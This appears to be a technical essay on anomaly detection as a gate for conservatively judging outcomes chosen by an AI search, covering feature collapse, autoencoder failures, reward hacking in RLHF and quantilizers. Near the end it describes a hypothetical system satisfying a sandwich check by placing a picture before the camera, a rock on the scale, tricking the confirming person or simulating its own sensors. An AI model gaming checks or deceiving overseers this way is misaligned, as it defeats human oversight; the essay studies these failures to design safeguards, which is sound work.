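Full independence is also rare in practice. For weaker dependence, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately a label can be guessed from the features. If seven expressions are equally common and the features carry 0.1 bits of information about the expression, at least 71 percent of guesses will be wrong, compared with 86 percent for blind guessing.

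To test for label blindness, they introduced "adjacent" benchmarks, in which the anomalies come from the same dataset as the normal data. They randomly held back a quarter of the classes as anomalies and repeated this three times for each dataset. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Method | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier trained with labels, confidence | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
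| Matching altered copies, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Matching altered copies, nearest neighbours | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Recognising rotations, Mahalanobis distance | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Filling in masked parts of the picture | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| Network pretrained on captioned pictures | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

Most of the methods without labels perform close to chance on faces and cars. The network that matches altered copies did well when the anomalies came from very different datasets, so ordinary benchmarks can hide this failure. The captioned pictures help explain the last row. Many captions named a car's make and model, but pictures captioned as angry often showed no face, only something like a clenched fist.

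Labels help because the network learns from them which property matters, but they don't make detection reliable. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the classifier trained with labels still missed 88 percent of the unfamiliar expressions. The known classes also cannot cover every property that may matter later. For example, Yang and colleagues point out that a medical dataset collected today cannot include diseases that appear in the future.

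### Autoencoders

Autoencoders can also miss anomalies, although they seem to avoid both problems because they have to rebuild the whole input from a short code. Using them for anomaly detection assumes that they learn to rebuild only normal items, so that anomalies have a large reconstruction error. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail even for anomalies arbitrarily far from the normal data.

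At its optimum, a linear autoencoder projects each item onto the leading principal components, so it misses the same novelty as the PCA residual.

Nonlinear autoencoders can behave the same way. In an example adapted from Bouman and Heskes, normal items have the form (a, a) with a between 0 and 1. The encoder computes the code c = max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the decoder returns (c/2, c/2), so it rebuilds every normal item perfectly.

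| Item | Code | Reconstruction error | Result from the error | Result from the code's density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | accept | accept |
| (1000, 1000) | 2,000 | 0 | accept | flag |
| (500, −499) | 1 | about 499,000 | flag | accept |

The reconstruction error misses the second item because the autoencoder extrapolates along the diagonal. A density fitted to the codes misses the third because its code is identical to that of a normal item. Bouman and Heskes also report that autoencoders can reconstruct anomalies between clusters of normal items well, and they find failures in real image data. They doubt that adding a density on the code would reliably fix the problem, because anomalies can have codes close to those of normal items.

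Using both tests together gives a stronger guarantee than either one alone. Suppose an accepted item x has a code within δ of the code of some normal example x′, and both items lie within e of their own reconstructions. If the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor L, the triangle inequality gives

‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2e + Lδ.

With e = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and L = 10, every accepted item lies within 0.7 of a normal example. This would bound the accept region of an autoencoder used for conservative judgement, but L can be very large for a deep decoder, which makes the bound useless. The bound also limits only Euclidean distance, so an accepted item can still be extremely rare.

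### Density and the question it answers

As with squaring a measurement, an encoder that loses nothing can still change which items look novel. If T is smooth and invertible, the density of the features is

p(T(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

so stretching the space around an item lowers its density and squeezing raises it. For example, take a measurement with a standard normal distribution and replace each value by the share of normal items below it. The new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An item six standard deviations above the mean becomes 0.999999999, where the density is the same as at the mean. As Li and colleagues note, the ratio of the anomalous density to the normal density does not change, because both are divided by the same factor. Using that ratio, however, requires a model of the anomalies.

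Their broader criticism is that feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, when the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. They also show that a better density model can be a worse detector. Suppose normal items follow a bell curve centred at 0 and anomalies follow one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs with the correct density for normal items gives an AUROC of 85.5 percent. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it describe the normal data very badly but raises the AUROC to 92.1 percent.

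This example depends on knowing that the anomalies lie to the right. If they were centred at −2, the correct density would still score 85.5 percent, but the distorted one would score only 7.9 percent. A user who does not know which anomalies to expect therefore has a reason to accept the correct density's lower score in the original example. The criticism is more serious for features than for density itself, because no density model can recover a difference that the encoder has removed.

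The mismatch also appears in language models. Li and colleagues tested BART, a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, on two other collections of sentence pairs. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, scores based on the uncertainty of its answers missed over 95 percent of the examples from one collection and over 92 percent from the other. These scores use only the model's output, so they may miss evidence of the change in its internal activations. The first collection also uses the same task as the training data, so a confident answer there may well be correct.

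### What a linear residual test can recover

A linear residual test, which uses the PCA reconstruction error of the features, can detect novelty that the encoder preserves but the classifier does not use. In the toy case with two measurements, suppose the trained features are x₁ and 0.001x₂. PCA with one component keeps the first feature. For the input (1, 1000), the second feature is 1, which is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean, so the residual test flags it. If training reduces the coefficient to exactly 0, the residual is always zero and the test detects nothing.

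The test misses novelties inside the kept subspace and handles curved patterns badly. If the features of normal items form a ring, the smallest flat subspace that contains them is the whole plane of the ring. An item at the centre then has zero residual, although no normal item is near it. A nearest-neighbour score on the same features would flag it.

To measure how much information the features have lost, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and anomalous images. Even with a very large pretrained vision network, its AUROC on a set of difficult anomalies was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this shortfall an irreducible error for any detector based on the features. That is too strong, because the shortfall could include differences that a nonlinear detector would find. For example, a linear classifier cannot separate a ring from its centre,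 although distance from the centre separates them perfectly.

A designer without examples of anomalies can still get some guidance on whether a residual test suits a particular network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used their measurements of how the known classes cluster and are arranged to predict a shortlist of suitable scores. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional architecture and tested it on another. The best score on the shortlist came closer to the best available score than any single fixed score did, reducing the average gap by 55 to 80 percent. However, the shortlist cannot compensate for collapse, because every score on it depends on the same network.

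## Judging outcomes conservatively from a reduced description

Most of the experiments so far tested detectors on anomalies collected beforehand. A gate for conservative judgement may instead receive anomalies produced by an AI system's search. The system looks for outcomes that score well on some objective and is allowed to carry out only those the gate accepts. This can go wrong even if the system isn't attacking the gate, because an ordinary search will move along a discarded direction if doing so improves the objective.

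### The burrito and the screwdriver

Arbital illustrates conservative judgement with an AI system that has to make a burrito safe to eat. Its users show it five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups will not include a condition about poison unless one of the examples requires it. The users could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the system might still accept one with ricin, and after a ricin example it might accept one with radioactive iodine. A conservative rule would accept only burritos similar to the five approved ones. None of those is poisonous, so the hope is that the rule will also exclude poisons that nobody thought to list.

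Reducing the data first can undo this advantage. The toxin level is practically zero in every approved burrito, so it has almost no variance, and PCA on unscaled measurements discards it even though it is what the approved burritos most reliably have in common. Scaling doesn't help if the level is exactly zero in every example, because its standard deviation is then zero too.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) say that a system shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects should make a fairly average screwdriver, not an extremely tiny one, even if tiny ones are cheaper. One approach they consider is to use dimensionality reduction to find the important features of the examples, then generate objects that resemble the examples in those features only. They doubt that this removes the edge cases, because if an autoencoder does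 the reduction, it may treat some very strange objects as matching the examples. They suggest that good anomaly detection could help, and propose building such a system and testing its limits.

Their doubt also applies to simpler reductions. If the features record a screwdriver's proportions but not its size, a tiny screwdriver has the same description as an ordinary one.

*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a conservative system that may refuse some good sandwiches but should not accept toxic or bizarre ones. A detector on reduced data can make both errors at once. In the running example, where the normal data have standard deviations of 10, 3 and 0.1, it rejected (25, 0, 0) and accepted (0, 0, 2000).

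Training can also keep a concept narrow by penalising the volume of its accept region, alongside the usual penalties for wrong answers and complexity. Volume is impractical to measure among raw pictures, so the penalty would use the region's volume among an autoencoder's codes. Many dimensions make this volume easier to estimate, because nearly all of a high-dimensional region lies close to its surface. Among 10,000 points spread evenly through a ball in 1,000 dimensions, even the one nearest the centre is typically 99 percent of the way out. A program could therefore estimate the volume by locating the boundary, without checking the interior.

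The penalty works only if the code has enough dimensions to keep the codes of unfamiliar inputs away from those of approved ones, and even then it can fail through feature collapse. A small volume of codes also doesn't imply a small volume of outcomes. With a linear map, outcomes can vary without limit along the discarded directions, however small the volume of codes becomes.

### How a search uses the discarded directions

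Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Taylor and colleagues quote this remark to explain why conservative concepts are needed.

In Russell's case the objective omits some variables. With a gate on reduced data, the test omits them, and the argument rests on three premises:

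1. The gate limits only the kept part of an outcome, because its accept region extends without limit along every discarded direction.
2. The objective depends partly on the discarded part, and increases along at least one discarded direction.
3. The search follows the objective. Among the outcomes it can reach, it picks the accepted one with the highest value.

If all three hold, the search tends to choose an outcome as far along the discarded direction as it can reach, even when the kept part of that outcome closely resembles the approved examples.

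To see this in the running example, let the objective be x₁ + x₃, and let each test accept 99 percent of normal items.

| Tests | Best accepted outcome | x₁ + x₃ | Standard deviations out in the third direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First two coordinates | none | no maximum | no limit |
| First two coordinates, and a residual test | (30.3, 0, 0.258) | 30.6 | 2.6 |
| Full Mahalanobis distance | (33.7, 0, 0.003) | 33.7 | 0.03 |

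Used alone, the two-coordinate test limits x₁ to 30.3 but does not limit x₃, so the system will raise x₃ as far as it physically can. If it can raise x₃ to 50, it will choose (30.3, 0, 50), which passes the test although it lies 500 standard deviations from the mean in the third direction.

The residual test limits x₃ separately to 0.258, and the search goes all the way to that limit. The full Mahalanobis test limits the whole outcome to 3.37 standard deviations. One unit of x₃ is ten standard deviations and one unit of x₁ is a tenth of one, so the search uses nearly all of that distance on x₁. Part of the gap between 30.6 and 33.7 comes from the thresholds, because two separate 99 percent tests together reject about 2 percent of normal items. If the pair rejected only 1 percent, its best outcome would score 32.8.

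A stronger incentive changes how the search uses the allowance but not its size. Under the full test, the best outcome for the objective x₁ + 100x₃ has x₃ = 0.238, and x₃ cannot exceed 0.337 whatever the objective.

Even with the full test, the search ends at the edge of the accept region, because the threshold only limits which outcomes are allowed and the system still uses its objective to pick among them. The outcome (33.7, 0, 0.003) is farther from the mean than 99 percent of normal items, so it is not the average screwdriver that Taylor and colleagues wanted.

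None of this requires the search to have any information about the detector. A search that also adapts to the gate's outputs is harder to stop, because the theorems on adaptive inputs show that even a secret random map eventually fails.

### Where the premises can fail

If the discarded directions contain only noise, drifting along them does no harm, but it wastes effort when the noise enters the objective. For example, if x₃ is the error in an estimate of quality, a search for high x₁ + x₃ finds outcomes with large errors instead of good outcomes.

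Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) report a case in which discarding information seems to have helped in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise a score called the reward. A separate network, the reward model, computes this score to estimate what people prefer. As training continues, language models often earn high rewards for answers people don't prefer, such as repetitive or overcautious ones. This is called reward hacking.

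Miao and colleagues trained the reward model to compress each answer into features that retain what predicts human preferences and discard the rest. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of answers generated before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted from each new answer's reward a multiple of its Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian. This judges outcomes conservatively from a reduced description, using a penalty that grows with distance instead of a threshold.

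The answers that the language model GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the earlier answers in the compressed features. In the features of an ordinary reward model, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably indicate hacking. The penalty also improved the answers. In tests of harmlessness with the model Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the version trained with the penalty in 39.2 percent of comparisons and the version without it in 16.3 percent, with ties in the rest. In tests of helpfulness, the lead was smaller, at 28.2 to 24.2 percent. Since GPT-4 looked for known kinds of hacking, the experiment gives little information about any kind that does not show up in the compressed features.

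Their design also removes the second premise. It computes the reward from the same compressed features as the penalty, so changing an answer in ways the features don't record cannot raise its reward. A designer could do the same in the running example by making x₁ the whole objective. The best accepted outcome would then have an x₁ of 30.3, and the search would gain nothing directly from moving x₃. But if people care about x₃, the system would not account for it.

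Maximising an objective that ignores a direction can still affect that direction through shared resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in which people value several attributes, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a robot maximises an objective that includes only some of them. They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were higher, lowering it would free resources for an included attribute, so the state would not maximise the robot's objective.

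The same thing can happen when a constraint limits the available outcomes. Suppose scarce supplies restrict today's outcomes to those with x₁ + 10x₃ ≤ 10, and the objective is x₁ alone. With the two-coordinate test, the search reaches an x₁ of 30.3 by lowering x₃ to −2.03, which is 20 standard deviations below the mean. The full Mahalanobis test stops it at an x₁ of 13.1 and an x₃ of −0.31. The second premise is therefore stronger than necessary. The argument requires only that outcomes whose kept part is better tend to have a more unusual discarded part.

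A critic could accept the argument and still object to testing every direction. Taylor and colleagues observe that a system may detect much finer differences than it can control when it makes something. In their example, the system makes screwdrivers but has none of the exact shades of paint used on the approved ones, so a sufficiently detailed test would reject every screwdriver it made.

Small differences also add up in the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose a new workshop makes acceptable products, but with a standard deviation 10 percent larger in each of 1,000 independent directions. A test on all 1,000 directions that refuses 1 percent of the old workshop's products refuses 97 percent of the new workshop's. A test on only 20 of the directions, set to refuse the same 1 percent of the old products, refuses about 5 percent of the new ones. Reduction makes the gate usable here, but it could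 also make the gate unsafe, depending on what the other 980 directions measure.

### Residual tests and agreement between views

For a linear map, the residual test is the remedy that takes the least work. It limits deviations in every discarded direction, needs no list of anomalies to guard against, and adds only one number to the score. However, in directions where normal items hardly vary, both the plain and the pooled versions allow deviations that are large relative to that variation. For example, the fourth direction added earlier has a standard deviation of 0.001, so a search could move 258 standard deviations along it within the plain test's allowance of 0.258. A residual test also can't recover anything that an encoder has already erased.

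A designer might instead score each outcome in many projections and accept it only if it passes in all of them. For one-dimensional projections, this amounts to a threshold on the largest deviation, which has to rise with the number of projections to keep the false alarm rate fixed. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the threshold is 2.6 standard deviations for one projection and 3.9 for 100 independent projections.

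Agreement between views also doesn't test relationships that no single view includes. If each view reads one of the two pressure gauges with a correlation of 0.9999, a search that rewards disagreement can set one gauge to 2.58 and the other to −2.58. Both views accept these readings, although the difference between them is 364 times its normal standard deviation.

Miao and colleagues compared their method with a related rule that trains several reward models and uses the lowest score. In the harmlessness tests with Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred their method's answers in 51.3 percent of comparisons and the lowest-score rule's in 14.9 percent. The two systems used different kinds of reward model, so the result doesn't show that using the lowest score is worse in general.

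### Referral to a person

Referring unusual outcomes to a person means fewer good ones are lost, because the person can approve them. Arbital proposes referral for plans as well as results. If building a burrito with a nanomachine had fewer side effects than any ordinary method, the system could flag that step and ask the user to check it. But a person who sees only flagged outcomes never sees (0, 0, 2), because the reduced detector rates it as perfectly typical.

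Taylor and colleagues discuss a precise version of referral called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. The learner keeps every rule consistent with the answers so far. It decides a case only when all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise asks a person. If one of the rules is correct and the person's answers contain no errors, each question eliminates at least one rule. A learner that starts with 20 rules therefore asks at most 19 questions and makes no mistakes.

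After a reduction, there may be no correct rule. If a safe burrito and a poisonous one share a description, every rule based on that description treats them alike. All the rules can then agree on the wrong answer, so the learner doesn't ask. But a designer may have to reduce the data to use efficient KWIK methods, because they exist only for simple sets of rules, such as small finite sets or linear rules in few dimensions.

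Replying to the burrito proposal, Christiano (2016) argued that a good enough judge would make a separate conservative concept unnecessary. Suppose "burrito" means whatever a judging process would accept, given enough time. If a system can learn which cases are clearly burritos, it can earn high rewards by making only those. Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether any judge could be safe from tampering and from poisons its builders did not know about.

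Christiano answered that the judge may need to be only modestly more powerful than the producer. If it examines 1 percent of the burritos, it can use 50 times the producer's resources on each. Christiano thinks the biggest open problem for this approach is finding a strategy that lets such a judge win. Occasional checks may be enough to train a system to avoid poison, but they leave 99 percent of the burritos unexamined, which is too many if a single poisoning is unacceptable.

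*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an agent whose caution depends on one adjustable number. Raising that number makes the agent more reluctant to cause unprecedented events, but the agent then needs more observations before it starts to act and is probably less likely to outperform a human.

### Weaker search

A designer can also leave the gate alone and weaken the search. The case for this is that a strong search can find errors too rare to appear in tests. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version for continuous measures of how good an outcome is, on a bounded space of outcomes. For any such measure and any tolerance, adding a thin spike at the worst outcome produces another measure that rates that outcome highest, yet stays within the tolerance on all but a tiny share of outcomes.

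Cross and colleagues illustrate a finite version with a railway junction. Two switches have four combined settings, one of which causes a crash, and an agent that misjudges only that setting may choose it. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and one misjudgement can still be enough. The theorems show that such measures exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. They also explain why a gate's error rate on sampled outcomes is a poor guide to its accuracy on the one outcome that a search selects.

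Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed. A quantilizer picks at random from the best 1 percent of options instead of taking the single best, with the 1 percent measured under some base distribution. Because those options have a total probability of 0.01 under that distribution, no kind of outcome can become more than 100 times as likely as it was before.

With the normal data as the base distribution and x₁ + x₃ as the objective, a quantilizer scores 26.7 on average, compared with 33.7 for an unrestricted search filtered by the full Mahalanobis test. The quantilizer keeps the probability that x₃ reaches 2 below 10⁻⁸⁶ without a gate or information about which directions matter.

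How well this works then depends on the base distribution. If the designer's generator of options gave x₃ a standard deviation of 10 instead of 0.1, the selected outcomes would have an average x₃ of about 19, which is 188 normal standard deviations. A generator fitted to reduced data could easily make this mistake, because its data don't determine how much x₃ should vary. Taylor and colleagues see the choice of base distribution as the main problem with quantilizers. Random options must be safe, and the best 1 percent of them must be good enough to do the job. A quantilizer can't select a useful outcome that the base distribution never produces.

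### Planted novelties

Before relying on a gate, a designer can shift normal items along each discarded direction and count how many the gate still accepts. In the running example, the two-coordinate test accepts 99 percent of items whatever the shift in the third direction, so it cannot detect such shifts. The added residual test flags 28 percent of items shifted by 0.2 and 99 percent of those shifted by 0.5. From these rates, the designer learns how large a deviation the gate can still miss with both tests in place.

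If a map reduces 1,000 measurements to 20, planting 100 items in each of the 980 discarded directions takes 98,000 evaluations, which a computer can do quickly. Someone who knows what the directions mean must then decide which misses matter.

This test doesn't cover combinations of directions, and there are 479,710 pairs alone. With the two gauges, shifting one reading at a time would not show how far apart a search could push the readings while they still passed in both views. Nonlinear encoders are harder to test because the directions they discard change from item to item, so planting novelties around a few approved items gives little assurance about the others.

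Running the intended search against the gate in a simulation is a more demanding test, because it produces the kind of outcomes that the gate will later judge. The designer can add any bad outcomes to the negative examples and repeat the search. Taylor and colleagues warn that many models, including neural networks, have further adversarial examples even after training on a large number. The simulation also has to include the discarded properties, or the search cannot exploit them.

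### Facts that nobody measured

Measurement is itself a reduction, and no residual test can recover information that the instruments never recorded. Arbital points out that a poisonous burrito and a safe one can produce identical images. It therefore proposes drawing the conservative boundary around the system's modeled causes of the images rather than the images themselves.

Taylor and colleagues give a similar example. A person puts a sandwich in a room, and the system's goal is to bring about a state with a similar low-dimensional description. The system could match all the present readings without a sandwich by putting a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and by tricking the person who presses a button to confirm the result. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest using features that help predict future readings, since moving the camera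 would reveal the picture.

A system that fed its own sensors a simulation could make the future readings match too. As a further safeguard, Taylor and colleagues suggest using features that change slowly. Just before entering the simulation, the system could still have looked and found no sandwich, so the description at that moment should differ from the approved one. If descriptions cannot change abruptly, the description of the simulated state should also differ. They say this idea still needs formal and experimental work.

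Limiting how an outcome is produced can give some protection even when a relevant measurement is missing. Arbital's conservative planner chooses to buy ingredients and cook them rather than assemble a burrito with nanomachines, because people usually make burritos by cooking. If ordinary cooking rarely produces poison, staying close to it keeps the risk low even though the planner doesn't measure poison.

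A quantilizer over ordinary cooking plans gives that protection a numerical bound. If one ordinary burrito in ten million contained a dangerous toxin, at most one in 100,000 burritos made from the selected plans would contain it. The bound assumes that the plans come from actual cooks and are complete in every detail. If a generator fills in what the records omit, such as where the onions came from, it may do so differently from any real cook, and the one-in-ten-million rate would then no longer apply.
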